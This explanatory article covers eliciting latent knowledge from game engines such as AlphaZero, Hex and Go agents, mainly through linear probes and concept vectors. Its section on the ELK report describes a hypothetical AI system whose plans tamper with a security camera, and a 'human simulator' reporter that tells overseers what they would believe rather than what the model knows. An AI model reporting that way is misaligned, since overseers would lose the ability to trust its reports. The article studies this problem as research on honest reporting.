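# Extracting superhuman knowledge from chess and Go engines as a test of eliciting latent knowledge

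## What a game engine knows and why it is hard to get out

A chess or Go engine is a program that takes a position and picks a move. The best engines have been stronger than the best people for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. The knowledge in a chess engine used to be easy to look up, because programmers had written it in by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluation inside Stockfish, the leading chess program of 2016, as a weighted sum of handmade features: material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety, the bishop pair and several more. Anyone could read in the source code how much weight Stockfish gave to a pair of bishops.

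The same paper introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that has no such list. Its knowledge of chess is stored in millions of numerical parameters, none of them set by hand. Much of that knowledge is latent, meaning that the program represents and can use it but does not state it in its output. Getting a model to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the report, is a general problem that AI safety researchers call *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). Game engines are a convenient test because they outplay everyone, yet many of their judgements can be checked.

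### How an AlphaZero-type engine works

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The *policy* p assigns a probability to each legal move. The *value* v estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). The network computes both in one pass, without examining any later positions.

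The explicit calculation happens in *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and moves down the tree, choosing the move with the highest Q + U at each step. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. A move with a high policy probability is therefore tried early, but its bonus shrinks with every visit, so the search keeps choosing it only if its results are good. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, it adds the position and stops. The network evaluates the new position once, and the result updates the averages for the moves that led there. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*,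 by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes this version of the search for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's forerunner in Go. When the simulations run out, the engine generally plays the move with the most visits.

Training uses no human games. A network with random parameters plays against itself, with the search choosing the moves for both sides. Every finished game supplies a result z, and every position in it supplies π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Gradient descent then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

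l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy towards the moves the search favoured, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as its own teacher. The policy learns to produce in a single pass what the search found by visiting hundreds of positions, so each round of training turns calculation into something more like judgement.

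AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained an AlphaZero network for a million steps and saved a copy every thousand steps. Researchers can use these *checkpoints* to find out when the network acquired a piece of knowledge, or to compare a weaker version of an engine with a stronger one.

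### Calculation and knowledge

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) give three reasons an engine can beat people: it may compute more, it may reason in new ways over ideas that people already have, or it may have ideas that nobody has. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge. Excluding computing power is sensible because knowing that the engine looked at 80 thousand positions a second doesn't help a person play, but a person might be able to learn a new idea, or a new use for an old one, from the engine.

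In practice, it is hard to separate what the network knows from what the search adds. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a 200-point advantage means a 75% chance of winning. With search, the program reached 5,185. The network alone, playing the move its policy ranked highest, reached 3,055, slightly below the early version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui (3,144) and far below the version that beat Lee Sedol (3,739). That network therefore needed search to play at a superhuman level. The network was also important to the search, since AlphaZero could hardly have beaten Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions if its network had not directed the search toward promising moves.

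Schut and colleagues write H for what humans know, including the abilities that rest on it, and M for the same in machines. M∩H is what both know, H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only machines know. AlphaGo Zero's training gives some evidence about M∩H and M−H. According to Silver and colleagues, the program rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer variants that were previously unknown. It learned a good part of H, but in a different order from people. Ladders, a type of capture that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

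Nobody knows how large M−H is, but strong players have guessed that it is large. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The program that prompted this remark lost 89 of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero some months later, which suggests that M also falls short of the truth of Go.

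The most famous candidate for M−H is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the commentators. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of such a move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, in a passage that Google Arts & Culture reproduces, explains that this was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a human player would choose the move. AlphaGo could forecast human play because, unlike AlphaZero, it had begun by learning from expert human games. For the same position, then, it predicted that a person would almost certainly play elsewhere and rated this move as the best.

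Schut and colleagues use move 37 as their example of machine-only knowledge, and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still singles it out ten years later as the play that showed what AI could do. But it is weaker evidence of such knowledge than its fame suggests. Its rarity proves little, because DeepMind gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000 for the 78th move of the fourth game, which Lee Sedol found himself and which helped him win. Move 37 is also only an output, so it doesn't show whether AlphaGo reached it through an idea or by calculation. Players could copy the move and argue about why it worked, but they couldn't tell from the board whether their reasons matched anything inside the network.

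### What would count as an honest answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the ELK problem its name. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. A model predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out plans whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some plans tamper with the camera so that the picture looks fine even though the diamond is gone. A model that predicts this picture accurately must somehow represent the tampering. The owner would like to ask the model whether the diamond is still there.

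The obvious approach is to add a second output to the model, a *reporter*, which uses the model's internal computation to answer questions in words. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays truthful on the hard ones. But this training can produce either of two very different reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the model has computed into human terms, so its answers match what a person should believe. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe on seeing the same evidence, and outputs that. The two give the same answers wherever people are right, so they have the same loss on the training set, and nothing in the data favours the direct translator. If the people who supply the answers make occasional mistakes, the data favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

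A position from Schut and colleagues shows the difference. AlphaZero, playing White, puts a bishop on g5, and Black moves a pawn from h7 to h6, driving the bishop back. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points for six. Schut and colleagues report that White stands better and that the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable. Without that pawn, White would be lost. Many amateurs would call the king safe, because it has castled and White has no queen left to attack it with.

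Suppose the network represents this weakness, and someone has trained a reporter on an amateur's answers to the question "Is Black's king in danger?", using only positions that the amateur judges correctly. With the pawn still on h7, both kinds of reporter would presumably output "no". With the pawn on h6, the direct translator would output "yes", while the human simulator would still output "no". The engine's value also rises, which shows the amateur that White is doing well but not why. An amateur who relies on his own judgment will then mark the direct translator's "yes" as wrong. Researchers have proposed running this sort of experiment on a real engine.

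### Probes and concept vectors

A researcher with access to the network can also examine its internal calculations. In the AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied, a position passes through 20 layers, and each layer turns it into 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. This list is the layer's *activation* for the position. Researchers can treat it as a point in 16,384-dimensional space.

A *probe* is a simple model that predicts a human concept from the activation. The concept must first exist as a function that assigns a number to every position. For the bishop pair, the function gives 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 if it does not. For a concept that comes in degrees, such as the mobility of the pieces, a linear probe has the form

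g(z) = w·z + b

where z is the activation, w holds one weight for each of its 16,384 numbers, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept the same sum goes through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1. McGrath and colleagues fitted w and b on up to 100,000 positions from human games by minimising the squared error, with a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero. They then scored the probe on positions that had played no part in the fitting. A high score means that the layer carries the concept in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

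The network's input already contains the whole position, and as McGrath and colleagues point out, no amount of processing can add information to it. The layers can make that information easier to extract. A successful probe therefore does not mean that the network discovered the information. Finding the bishop pair with a probe is not very surprising, since anyone can see it on the board. A more interesting result would be a concept that a weighted sum cannot recover from the raw board but can recover from the tenth or fifteenth layer.

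A *concept vector* is a direction in activation space that a researcher takes to represent one concept. The dot product v·z of the concept vector v and an activation z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. Researchers can get this vector from the weights of a probe or from methods that use no human labels, such as the one Schut and colleagues devised for AlphaZero. Both approaches assume that networks store concepts as directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence behind it, and accept that they may miss concepts that the network stores in some other way.

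A probe is a very small reporter, so the ELK problem applies to it too. The problem is minor when an exact rule supplies the labels, as with the bishop pair, but more serious when the labels are an amateur's opinions of who is winning. Counting material is a weighted sum over the pieces on the board, so a linear probe can score well on those labels by learning to count material. It would then be a simple human simulator, wrong about the queen sacrifice just as the amateur is.

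### Why games, and what people want from them

Games have several advantages for this work. Strength is measurable, so researchers can confirm that the engine is better than the people who question it. Many of its answers can also be checked. A stronger engine, or the same one with more time, can review a verdict on who stands better. For chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, exhaustive endgame tables, which players have also studied, give the result under perfect play. H is also unusually well documented, whereas in medicine or physics it would be much harder to say where human knowledge stops. Centuries of theory and large archives of games record what people know about chess, and Stockfish's old evaluation function expresses a fair amount of it as code that researchers can use directly as labels.

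Engines and tables can show who wins and which move is best, but not whether a king is "in danger", because that is a vague human concept. The questions people most want to ask are often of this type. Chess also differs from the diamond example because the amateur can see every piece and lacks only the judgement, whereas the diamond's owner cannot see what happens behind the camera.

People who try to extract knowledge from an engine may have either of two goals. The first is to get answers in concepts they already have. For example, an amateur knows what it means for a king to be in danger, but needs the engine to judge whether it is in danger in a particular position. Christiano and colleagues have this goal, since they ask about plain facts, such as whether a camera shows what is really in the room. Extraction succeeds in this sense if it gives correct answers in positions that the person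 asking would have misjudged.

The other goal is to extract concepts that people lack, the contents of M−H. People cannot ask for these concepts because they have no words for them yet. Extraction succeeds if a person can afterwards find good moves that they could not find before. Achieving one goal does not achieve the other. A perfect probe for the bishop pair teaches a grandmaster nothing new, and a grandmaster who learns a new pattern from AlphaZero's play still has no reporter to trust on the next question.

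## Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and trained without human games, would develop chess concepts like those of humans. They released a preprint in 2021 and published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Other researchers had already found human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those systems had learned from pictures and text that people produced. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, so it cannot have copied its concepts from anyone.

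Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, co-authored the study and judged games between different checkpoints while his colleagues examined the activations. The study covers only the network, not the tree search. The move AlphaZero "prefers" is therefore the one with the highest policy probability, which is not always the move the full program would play.

### Turning chess knowledge into labels

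Somebody has to write the functions that supply the probes with labels. McGrath and colleagues took many of theirs from the handmade evaluation in Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of the engine. They used its separate scores, such as those for threats, passed pawns and space, as well as the total that combines them. Most of these scores come in a version for each side, and the researchers concentrated on the difference between the two. For threats in the middle game, for example,

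c_threats = c_threats(White) − c_threats(Black)

They also wrote 116 functions of their own for more specific features, such as forks, pins, open files that both sides contest with rooks or queens, and details of pawn structure.

Stockfish 8 was out of date by 2021, but McGrath and colleagues chose it because Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had compared AlphaZero with that version in their book *Game Changer* (2019). Doggers points out in the Chess.com report *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that Stockfish 8 also has readable parts, whereas later versions use a neural network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of another chess network, still uses the Stockfish 8 terms, partly to keep its measurements comparable with the earlier ones.

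Some of these labels are factual, such as whether a king is in check, but the king safety score comes from a formula that programmers chose because it made Stockfish play well. A probe for king safety therefore tests whether AlphaZero's activations can reproduce that formula's scores. A stronger player might have a better concept of king safety that fits the formula badly.

### One concept from label to score

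One of the purpose-written functions tests whether the opponent could checkmate the side to move in one move, if it were the opponent's turn. Suppose that White and Black have each moved the king's pawn two squares, White has a bishop on c4 and a queen on h5, Black's only other move was knight to c6, and it is Black's turn. White threatens mate by capturing the f7 pawn with the queen, which the bishop would protect, so the function returns 1. If Black's queen were on e7 instead of its starting square, it could capture the white queen on f7, and the function would return 0.

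This concept is hard to recover from the raw board with a weighted sum, because the sum gives a black queen on e7 the same weight in every position, while the queen's importance depends on where White's queen and bishop are. A probe would recover the concept much more easily from a layer that had already computed which squares each side controls.

To get their data, McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive of human play, took every position and removed duplicates. For yes-or-no concepts they balanced the data, so that half the positions had the feature and half did not. Rare features left them with fewer examples, but never fewer than 50,363 for training. They set aside another 30,000 positions for the final test. The network processed each position, and the researchers recorded the activation z at one layer. They then chose the weights w and the constant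 b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (σ(w·z + b) − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

where c is the label, N is the number of training positions and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For concepts that come in degrees, the formula is the same without σ. The number λ sets the price of using large weights or many of them, and the researchers picked it by checking performance on a separate validation set. The chess network itself stayed fixed throughout.

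The score for a yes-or-no concept is 2a − 1, where a is the share of test positions that the probe classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0, and 90% correct gives 0.8. For the other concepts the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average label. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always outputs the average gets 0.

McGrath and colleagues repeated this procedure for every layer and for checkpoints throughout training, which gave each concept a grid of scores by network depth and training time. They call a plot of this grid a *what-when-where plot*. Because the positions always come from the same human games, a change in score between checkpoints must come from a change in the network.

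Two edges of the grid are controls. Layer zero is the raw input, so a high score there means that the concept was already easy to read off the board. Training step zero is a network with random parameters. This second control is necessary because even a random network turns the board into thousands of new combinations of its features, and a linear probe may find some of them useful by luck. The researchers also tried replacing the labels with random numbers. The probes then scored zero everywhere, so they were not flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels.

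The score for the mate threat concept keeps rising through the layers of the trained network. McGrath and colleagues infer from this that the network represents some direct consequences of the opponent's possible moves, rather than leaving them all to the search. In the 2022 version, they say only that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded".

### Which concepts the probes recovered

| Concept | Source of the label | Result |
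|---|---|---|
| Total evaluation | Stockfish 8 | r² above 0.75 after layer 10, from 64,000 training steps on |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | Purpose-written | High, and rising throughout the network |
| Side to move can capture the queen | Purpose-written | High, rising over the first layers |
| Threats | Stockfish 8 | Relatively low, with an early peak and then a sharp fall |
| Material imbalance | Stockfish 8 | Early peak, with a fall in later layers after 100,000 steps |
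| One side's piece count | Purpose-written | High everywhere, including on the raw board |
| Pawns on the colour of a bishop's squares | Purpose-written | Low even at its peak |
| Random numbers | Control | Zero everywhere |

The result for the total evaluation surprised the researchers. An r² of 0.75 means that the probe's average squared error is a quarter of what it would be if the probe always output the average, so its typical error is about half a standard deviation. Nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded agreement with Stockfish. The r² was very low early in training, began to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000.

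Many other concepts followed a similar pattern. Their scores stayed low until around 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rose quickly across about the first ten layers and changed little in later layers. A second AlphaZero, trained from a different random start, produced similar plots.

The failures are harder to interpret, because a low score in this study does not show that the network lacks a concept. Many of the concepts that probed badly involve pawns, and a few scored close to zero in every layer. McGrath and colleagues suspect that their penalty on probe weights is partly responsible. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe for a pawn concept may need many weights, which the penalty discourages. This effect can be strong. For material, the probes could recover each side's piece count from the raw board but not the difference between the two counts,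 although the difference is just one sum minus another and an unpenalised probe should recover both.

Threats and material imbalance raise a different problem, because their probe scores rise and then fall in later layers. (Imbalance is Stockfish's adjustment of the material count for the particular mix of pieces.) McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use this information midway through its computation and then discard it, or that later layers may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. AlphaZero may also have developed a better notion of a threat than the one in Stockfish's 2016 formula. This would fit their remark that, as AlphaZero grew stronger, its representation of threats first moved closer to Stockfish's and then away from it. Sadler and Regan had already concluded from AlphaZero's games that it treats imbalance differently from Stockfish. A probe score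 alone doesn't show whether a network never formed a concept or developed a better version than the human one.

### When the probe was better than its labels

McGrath and colleagues examined the roughly 15 positions (0.05% of the test set) where the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation made its worst errors. In 12 of them, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's. In all 12, White could recapture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

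Stockfish's evaluation function counts only what is on the board at that moment, which works because Stockfish's search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, when one queen has been captured and the other is about to be, so its network has to allow for the recapture to estimate the result accurately. The activations seem to include this allowance, and it affected the probe's output.

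Most chess players would presumably prefer the probe's answer to the label here, but the scoring rule counts these positions as the probe's worst failures. Christiano and colleagues describe this difficulty in training a reporter. The probe gave the better answer anyway, which is somewhat encouraging. But 12 positions chosen for their extreme errors are weak evidence, and a more flexible probe might have learned to reproduce Stockfish's mistake.

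### When AlphaZero learns what the pieces are worth

A concept can be present in the activations without having much to do with AlphaZero's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the network's value v directly from human concepts, without using the activations at all. They fitted

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

where c is now a list of concept scores for a position and w gives each of them a weight. The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, the same range as the value. They fitted the weights to 100,000 positions, separately for each checkpoint, and watched the weights change as training went on.

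In the simplest version, c contains only five numbers: how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the side to move has than its opponent. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. Beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Although nobody had given AlphaZero these values, its weights came close to them by 128,000 steps, about an eighth of the way through training.

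These piece values are still only averages over many positions. Schut and colleagues describe a queen sacrifice after which White stands better, although a formula with the conventional values would put White three pawns down.

The second version used six of Stockfish's broader scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, space and threats. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. At the start of training, none of the weights differed significantly from zero. Material and space became significant first, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps and stayed small until about 32,000. McGrath and colleagues also found that material later became somewhat less important as king safety became more so. Human beginners learn in much the same order, counting pieces first and only later learning when to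 disregard the count.

Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 steps, but the weight soon fell back to almost zero. A probe can detect imbalance in the early layers but not in the last layer before the policy and value outputs. The two results separately suggest that imbalance contributes little directly to the network's evaluation, even though it can be read from inside the network.

Because concepts such as mobility and space tend to go together, the weight of one depends on whether the formula includes the other. The regression identifies which human concepts can be used to predict AlphaZero's value, but the network may compute that value in a quite different way.

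### Kramnik's reading of the games

Kramnik gave his assessment before seeing the other results. He studied games between versions of AlphaZero from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps, with each version playing the next. The 32,000-step version won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step version. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss. For the last pairing, the paper reports 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the stronger version, which adds up to only 80 of the 100 games.

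According to Kramnik, the earliest version evaluated material crudely and lost games through bad exchanges, while the version at 32,000 steps evaluated it soundly. The next difference he noticed was in king safety. The 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was better at judging which attacks would work, so it could sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend well and win with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference between the last two versions in positional play and endgames.

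Kramnik's account agrees with the regressions on the order and rough timing. Together they are better support than either alone, because Kramnik was judging moves and the regressions used only the value. His account is still one expert's opinion, though, and he is trained to describe games in terms of material and king safety and would probably find those themes in any player's development.

According to Doggers, Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learns tactical skill before positional skill. The researchers tested this by having AlphaZero play from separate sets of tactical and positional openings, but found only circumstantial evidence for it.

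### Openings, and a history that can be run again

Human chess theory developed only once, so nobody can know whether it had to develop in the order it did. Nenad Tomašev, a co-author, told Chess.com that AlphaZero could serve as a "Petri dish" for this question because researchers can retrain it from scratch.

McGrath and colleagues compared the first moves of AlphaZero's policy with those in five centuries of recorded human games, using entropy to measure how widely the choices were spread. White has 20 possible first moves, and an even spread over all of them has an entropy of 4.32 bits. They found that AlphaZero began with an even spread and narrowed to an average of 2.86 bits after a million training steps, which is equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human openings became more varied over time. Between 1400 and 1800, nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares, and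 the entropy was just 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

The contrast between human and AlphaZero opening histories may be weaker evidence about human and machine minds than it appears. The human archive contains games by fairly expert players, who had presumably rejected most first moves before anyone recorded their games, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner. McGrath and colleagues mention this difference and leave the explanation open.

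AlphaZero learned its basic openings in a short burst. For the first 25,000 training steps, its policy gave all moves roughly equal probability. Over about the next 30,000 steps, the two most popular human first moves, which advance the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, quickly gained probability. Black's four classical replies to the king's pawn began with a combined 20% of the probability, as expected if all 20 legal moves were equally likely, and reached 80% by about 60,000 steps. The burst overlaps with the period in which the probe scores rise and material and mobility gain weight in the value. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn those concepts before it could recognise a good opening. The overlap doesn't establish this, however, because a network that is improving quickly gets better at many things at once.

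The most useful result for anyone who hopes to learn from an engine concerns the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings. At Black's third move, many experts regard two replies as equally good. One is a small pawn move, and the other is a knight move called the Berlin defence. The Berlin used to have a slightly worse reputation, until Kramnik played it successfully in his world championship match against Garry Kasparov in 2000. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at the policy after a million steps:

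| Training run | Berlin defence | Pawn move |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

In the second run, the superhuman player gives the Berlin 46 times the probability of the pawn move, so someone who had only that run might conclude that the pawn move is a mistake. The first run suggests the opposite. A low probability doesn't necessarily mean that a move is bad, because the policy is trained to predict which move the search will choose. Together, the four runs support the human view that neither reply is clearly better. Other move preferences extracted from a single network could also be accidents of training, and retraining is one of the few ways to find out.

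### Looking for patterns without labels

All the probes depend on concepts that somebody had already named and written as code. McGrath and colleagues made one attempt to do without them, using *non-negative matrix factorisation*. The method takes a large table of activations A, in which no number is negative, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ W·H

Table H lists a limited number of factors, which are groups of the network's 256 channels that tend to be active together. Table W records how strongly each factor is present on each square in each position. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so factors can only add to one another. This tends to break the activations into parts that a person can look at separately.

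McGrath and colleagues could then display a factor as a map on the chessboard and try to guess what it stood for. Some factors seemed to show threats from the opponent's pieces, and others marked good moves for the player. But the researchers could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. McGrath told ChessBase that there were "loads of factors we don't understand yet".

The probing results also suggest that much of what the later layers do doesn't match any named chess concept. Scores for human concepts usually stop rising around layer 10 of the network's 20 layers. The last ten must still do something useful, because training would not otherwise have shaped them. They may be choosing among moves or computing features outside the researchers' list. McGrath and colleagues conclude that their concepts describe only the earlier layers and that the later ones need new methods of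 discovery, a problem Schut and colleagues later took up.

Kramnik had the impression that AlphaZero relies on certain patterns that make little sense to people. He told Chess.com that human players might be missing some very important ones. The probes could not have confirmed this, since they can find a concept only if someone has already written a function for it. The study provides good evidence about M∩H, the knowledge that people and AlphaZero share, but little about M−H, the knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack.

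### What a high score can mean

A high probe score might come from the board rather than from anything the network has learned. McGrath and colleagues handle this objection well. They compare the situation to an encrypted picture, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. If the score is low on the raw board and in a random network but high in the trained one, the difference must come from training. The total evaluation passes this test, but one side's piece count does not.

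The controls are less helpful when a probe succeeds by detecting something correlated with the concept. Half the positions in the mate-threat data contain a threat, and many of the others are presumably quiet positions in which the king is not under attack. A probe could do well on this data even if the network represented only that the king was under heavy attack. A stricter test would use negative examples in which the attack is equally heavy but no mate is threatened.

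Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tried something similar with a different network, an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six strategic concepts on expert-labelled positions from ordinary chess, then tested them on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. The principles of good play are largely the same in Chess960, but the familiar arrangements are gone. Accuracy for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with the best of their three methods, and accuracy for pawn play in the centre from 85.7% to 74.6%.

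Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and does not understand the concepts. Their results suggest that the probes had partly learned arrangements that accompany a concept in ordinary chess. But the problem could be in the probes as much as in the network. The network also plays Chess960 far worse than ordinary chess, so its activations may be generally less informative there. The samples are also small. The ordinary positions came from a collection of 1,500, whereas McGrath and colleagues trained on up to 100,000 positions per concept.

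In the same study, accuracy fell from around 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15, which the researchers describe as a drift towards "alien" representations. McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar fall for threats and imbalance and offered more ordinary explanations for it. They also found that mate threat became easier to read in deeper layers, so human concepts do not have to fade in the later layers of every chess network.

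Even a probe that has found the right concept does not show that the concept affects play. McGrath and colleagues state that methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. They did not use causal methods because they would have had to assume a causal structure that might misrepresent how the network works. Showing that AlphaZero uses a concept would take an experiment that changes the activations and checks whether the chosen move changes too.

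## Whether the network uses a concept that can be read from it

A network *encodes* a concept if a probe can read it from the activations, and *uses* the concept if its moves or evaluations would change without that information. Information from the input may survive in the activations without affecting the output, so a network can encode a concept it doesn't use. A network can also play as if it had a concept that no probe detects, either because it stores the concept in an unexpected form or because the search finds the same moves by calculation. Researchers encountered both problems when they applied probing to Hex, Go and other chess engines.

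### Hex positions that test a concept

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on the empty cells of a board, and the pieces are never moved or removed. Black wins by building an unbroken chain from top to bottom, and White wins by building one from left to right.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-type agent with an eight-layer network that played Hex on a 9 × 9 board. Playing as Black, which wins with perfect play, the agent beat MoHex, a strong Hex program, in 92% of games.

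They tested nine patterns from Hex guides. The simplest is the *bridge*, in which two pieces of one colour do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the owner can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Seven of the patterns help their owner in similar ways. The other two concern cells that are not worth filling, such as a *dead cell*, which cannot affect the result whichever colour fills it.

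Lovering and colleagues made about 2,500 boards for each concept. The boards without the pattern had the same kinds of pieces in random places, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps the information on the board but makes its patterns meaningless in Hex. They ran the rearranged boards through the network, trained a second set of probes on the results, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first to get each probe's *selectivity*. Probes easily detected two patterns in which a chain of moves runs along the edge of the board, but their selectivity was low, perhaps because there are few ways to arrange pieces along an edge.

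To test whether the agent uses each pattern, the researchers built 100 positions per pattern. In the bridge test, Black's bridge is the last gap in a chain across the board. White fills one of the bridge's two cells, and Black wins by filling the other. If Black plays elsewhere, White can win. The agent passes the dead-cell test if it never fills the dead cell while playing out the rest of the game against itself.

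By the end of training, the agent could win with all seven helpful patterns, and the probes could read them from the network. The agent began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training, before probe accuracy had risen 5% above its starting level. The search also improved on these tests before the policy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds a pattern first and the network learns it later, as training moves the policy towards the moves the search selects.

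That order makes sense given how such agents learn, but it also shows a weakness of the tests. In the bridge test, a search that tries the saving move reaches a won position whether or not anything in the network represents a bridge, so the agent's early successes may come from calculation rather than use of a concept. Lovering and colleagues also point out that an agent could pass every test for a helpful pattern with one general idea, interrupting a chain that is about to win. They didn't alter the activations, so they could not show that the information the probes found caused the winning moves.

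An agent can also fail a behavioral test for a concept that its network represents. At the end of training, the agent still filled useless cells in 25% of the tests. But its training rewarded every win equally, however long it took, and in one position where Black had already secured the win, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. It could have represented a cell as dead and filled it anyway, since a wasted move didn't reduce its reward if it still won. The probes also scored lower on the two patterns of useless cells, so training may have put little pressure on the network to learn them. Lovering and colleagues warn that this will matter when people try to learn from machines, because a concept that is useful to people may make no difference to an agent that wins without it.

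### Words from Go teachers

Many of the concepts Go players use, unlike Hex patterns, have no exact definition. It would be hard to write a function that detects *sente*, roughly the initiative, or good *shape*. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) instead took their labels from 458,182 comments on 9,524 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. For each of 30 common Go terms, and for 60 ordinary words as a control, they trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the comment on a position contained that word.

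The study compared two networks. One had learned by imitating the moves in 228,000 games and reached a rating of about 1,900 Elo on a public Go server, where it played people and other programs. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

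| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | Quality of a group of stones | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

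The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from a random one. Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules that let a program find cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board. Probes for these four features averaged 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo, while probes for the Go terms averaged 0.68 and 0.70. Much of the gap probably comes from the comments, because reviewers mention things that never happened in the game and often leave out things that both players can see.

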